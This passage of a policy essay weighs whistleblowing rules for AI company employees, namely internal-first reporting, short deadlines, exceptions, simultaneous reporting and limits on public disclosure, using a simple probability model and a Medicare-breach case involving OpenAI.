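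Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to tell the Australian government in late August. An internal-first rule would have required them to first tell the company something it already knew. If they also had to wait for the company to finish investigating, they might have gained nothing by reporting. A direct report could have reached the government about two weeks before OpenAI's email did. However, SB 53 might not have protected an employee in California who made one, because the law does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

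The case also shows that reaching an authority does not guarantee a quick response. Services Australia took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government. An employee's warning sent to the same inbox might have waited just as long. In the model, r may be low even for an authority that wants to act if nobody is ready to receive the report.

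### Short deadlines

A legislature that wanted companies to hear concerns first could limit the harm from waiting by setting a short deadline. It could give the company two working days to respond, or set the deadline far enough before the release that an authority would always have time to act. The deadline should apply only to a decision about the immediate danger, because a full investigation may take much longer. For example, the company could decide within two days to postpone a release while it kept investigating.

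A short deadline reduces delay but does little to prevent suppression, since a manager can delete test logs in an afternoon. Suppose the deadline is short enough that waiting doesn't reduce the authority's chance of preventing the harm, so r′ rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the chance of suppression, s, is still 0.5, internal-first beats direct reporting only if f, the chance that the internal report prevents the harm, is above 0.33. That is only slightly below the original threshold of 0.375.

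The law would also have to define an adequate response. If any reply counted, the company could keep the employee waiting by saying it was looking into the matter. If only a complete solution counted, the employee could go to regulators or the public while the company was making good progress. Ohio's standard, that the company correct the problem or make a reasonable, good-faith effort to do so, falls between these two but still leaves the employee to judge the company's effort.

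### Exceptions for danger and concealment

Exceptions to an internal-first rule let employees go straight to an authority when telling the company would do the most harm. In the model's original example, the company suppressed 30 of 100 concerns. If employees could identify all 30 in advance and take them directly to an authority, the authority would get 15 fixed, and the internal-first score would rise from 0.52 to 0.67. If employees could identify only ten, the score would be 0.57.

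These gains depend on employees being willing to use the exceptions. Someone who suspects that a manager will destroy evidence may have no proof until it happens. More employees would use the exception if the law protected those who acted on a reasonable suspicion than if it required a court to find that the manager would have destroyed something.

An exception for serious danger could also cover most of the AI concerns that matter. An employee would probably qualify if a model due for release in three weeks might help someone kill thousands of people. The internal-first rule would then apply mainly to smaller or less urgent problems, but employees with serious concerns would still have to work out whether the exception covered them. A legislature could avoid this by listing specific situations that qualify, such as an undisclosed dangerous-capability result before a planned release.

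### Reporting to both at once

An employee who reports to the company and the authority at the same time gives the company an early warning without making the authority wait. In 2011, the SEC took this approach to whistleblower awards by giving employees credit for reporting internally before or at the same time as they contacted the agency.

Suppose the company and the authority both receive the report, and either can fix the problem. If their chances of success are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − r), which is 0.70 at f = 0.4 and r = 0.5. That may be too optimistic, because the company could still destroy evidence the authority needs. If suppression defeats the authority in half of the cases the company does not fix, the chance falls to 0.55, which is still higher than 0.52 for internal-first and 0.50 for going only to the authority.

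Simultaneous reporting could do worse if the authority's involvement made the company defensive. Under the more pessimistic assumption, simultaneous reporting would lose its advantage over internal-first if f fell from 0.4 to below 0.36. The authority might also receive more reports of problems the company would have fixed by the next day. It could handle some of these by recording the concern, asking the company to preserve evidence and checking a few days later whether the problem remained.

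A law should not *require* simultaneous reports. An employee who has good reason to fear that managers will alter the test logs needs to report to the authority first, so that it can secure the evidence before the company learns of the concern.

### Stricter conditions only for publication

Another option is to let employees report to either the company or the authorities, and to set extra conditions only on public disclosure. This limits the spread of dangerous information without giving a manager suspected of wrongdoing advance notice of every external report.

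In their guide, Ganz and Koch recommend something similar for the United States, with a protected internal channel, ideally run by the board, and confidential and anonymous reporting to authorities and members of Congress. They note that international best practice also protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. But they advise against including that protection in American law because it would be unprecedented there. Their argument is about political feasibility and doesn't show that leaving out the protection would prevent more harm.

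If the law never protects employees who go public, they have to depend on the authorities. Exceptions like those in Article 15 of the EU directive protect employees who go public when an authority is unlikely to act or the danger cannot wait. Such exceptions could still require employees to leave out technical details that would help someone misuse the model.

The authorities would also have to respond faster than most whistleblowing laws require. Ganz and Koch want them to have access to technical experts and to meet deadlines, but the EU time limits they cite as an example would be too long for the evaluator. An AI whistleblowing office could ask for the planned release date on its reporting form and have an expert read the most urgent reports the same day.
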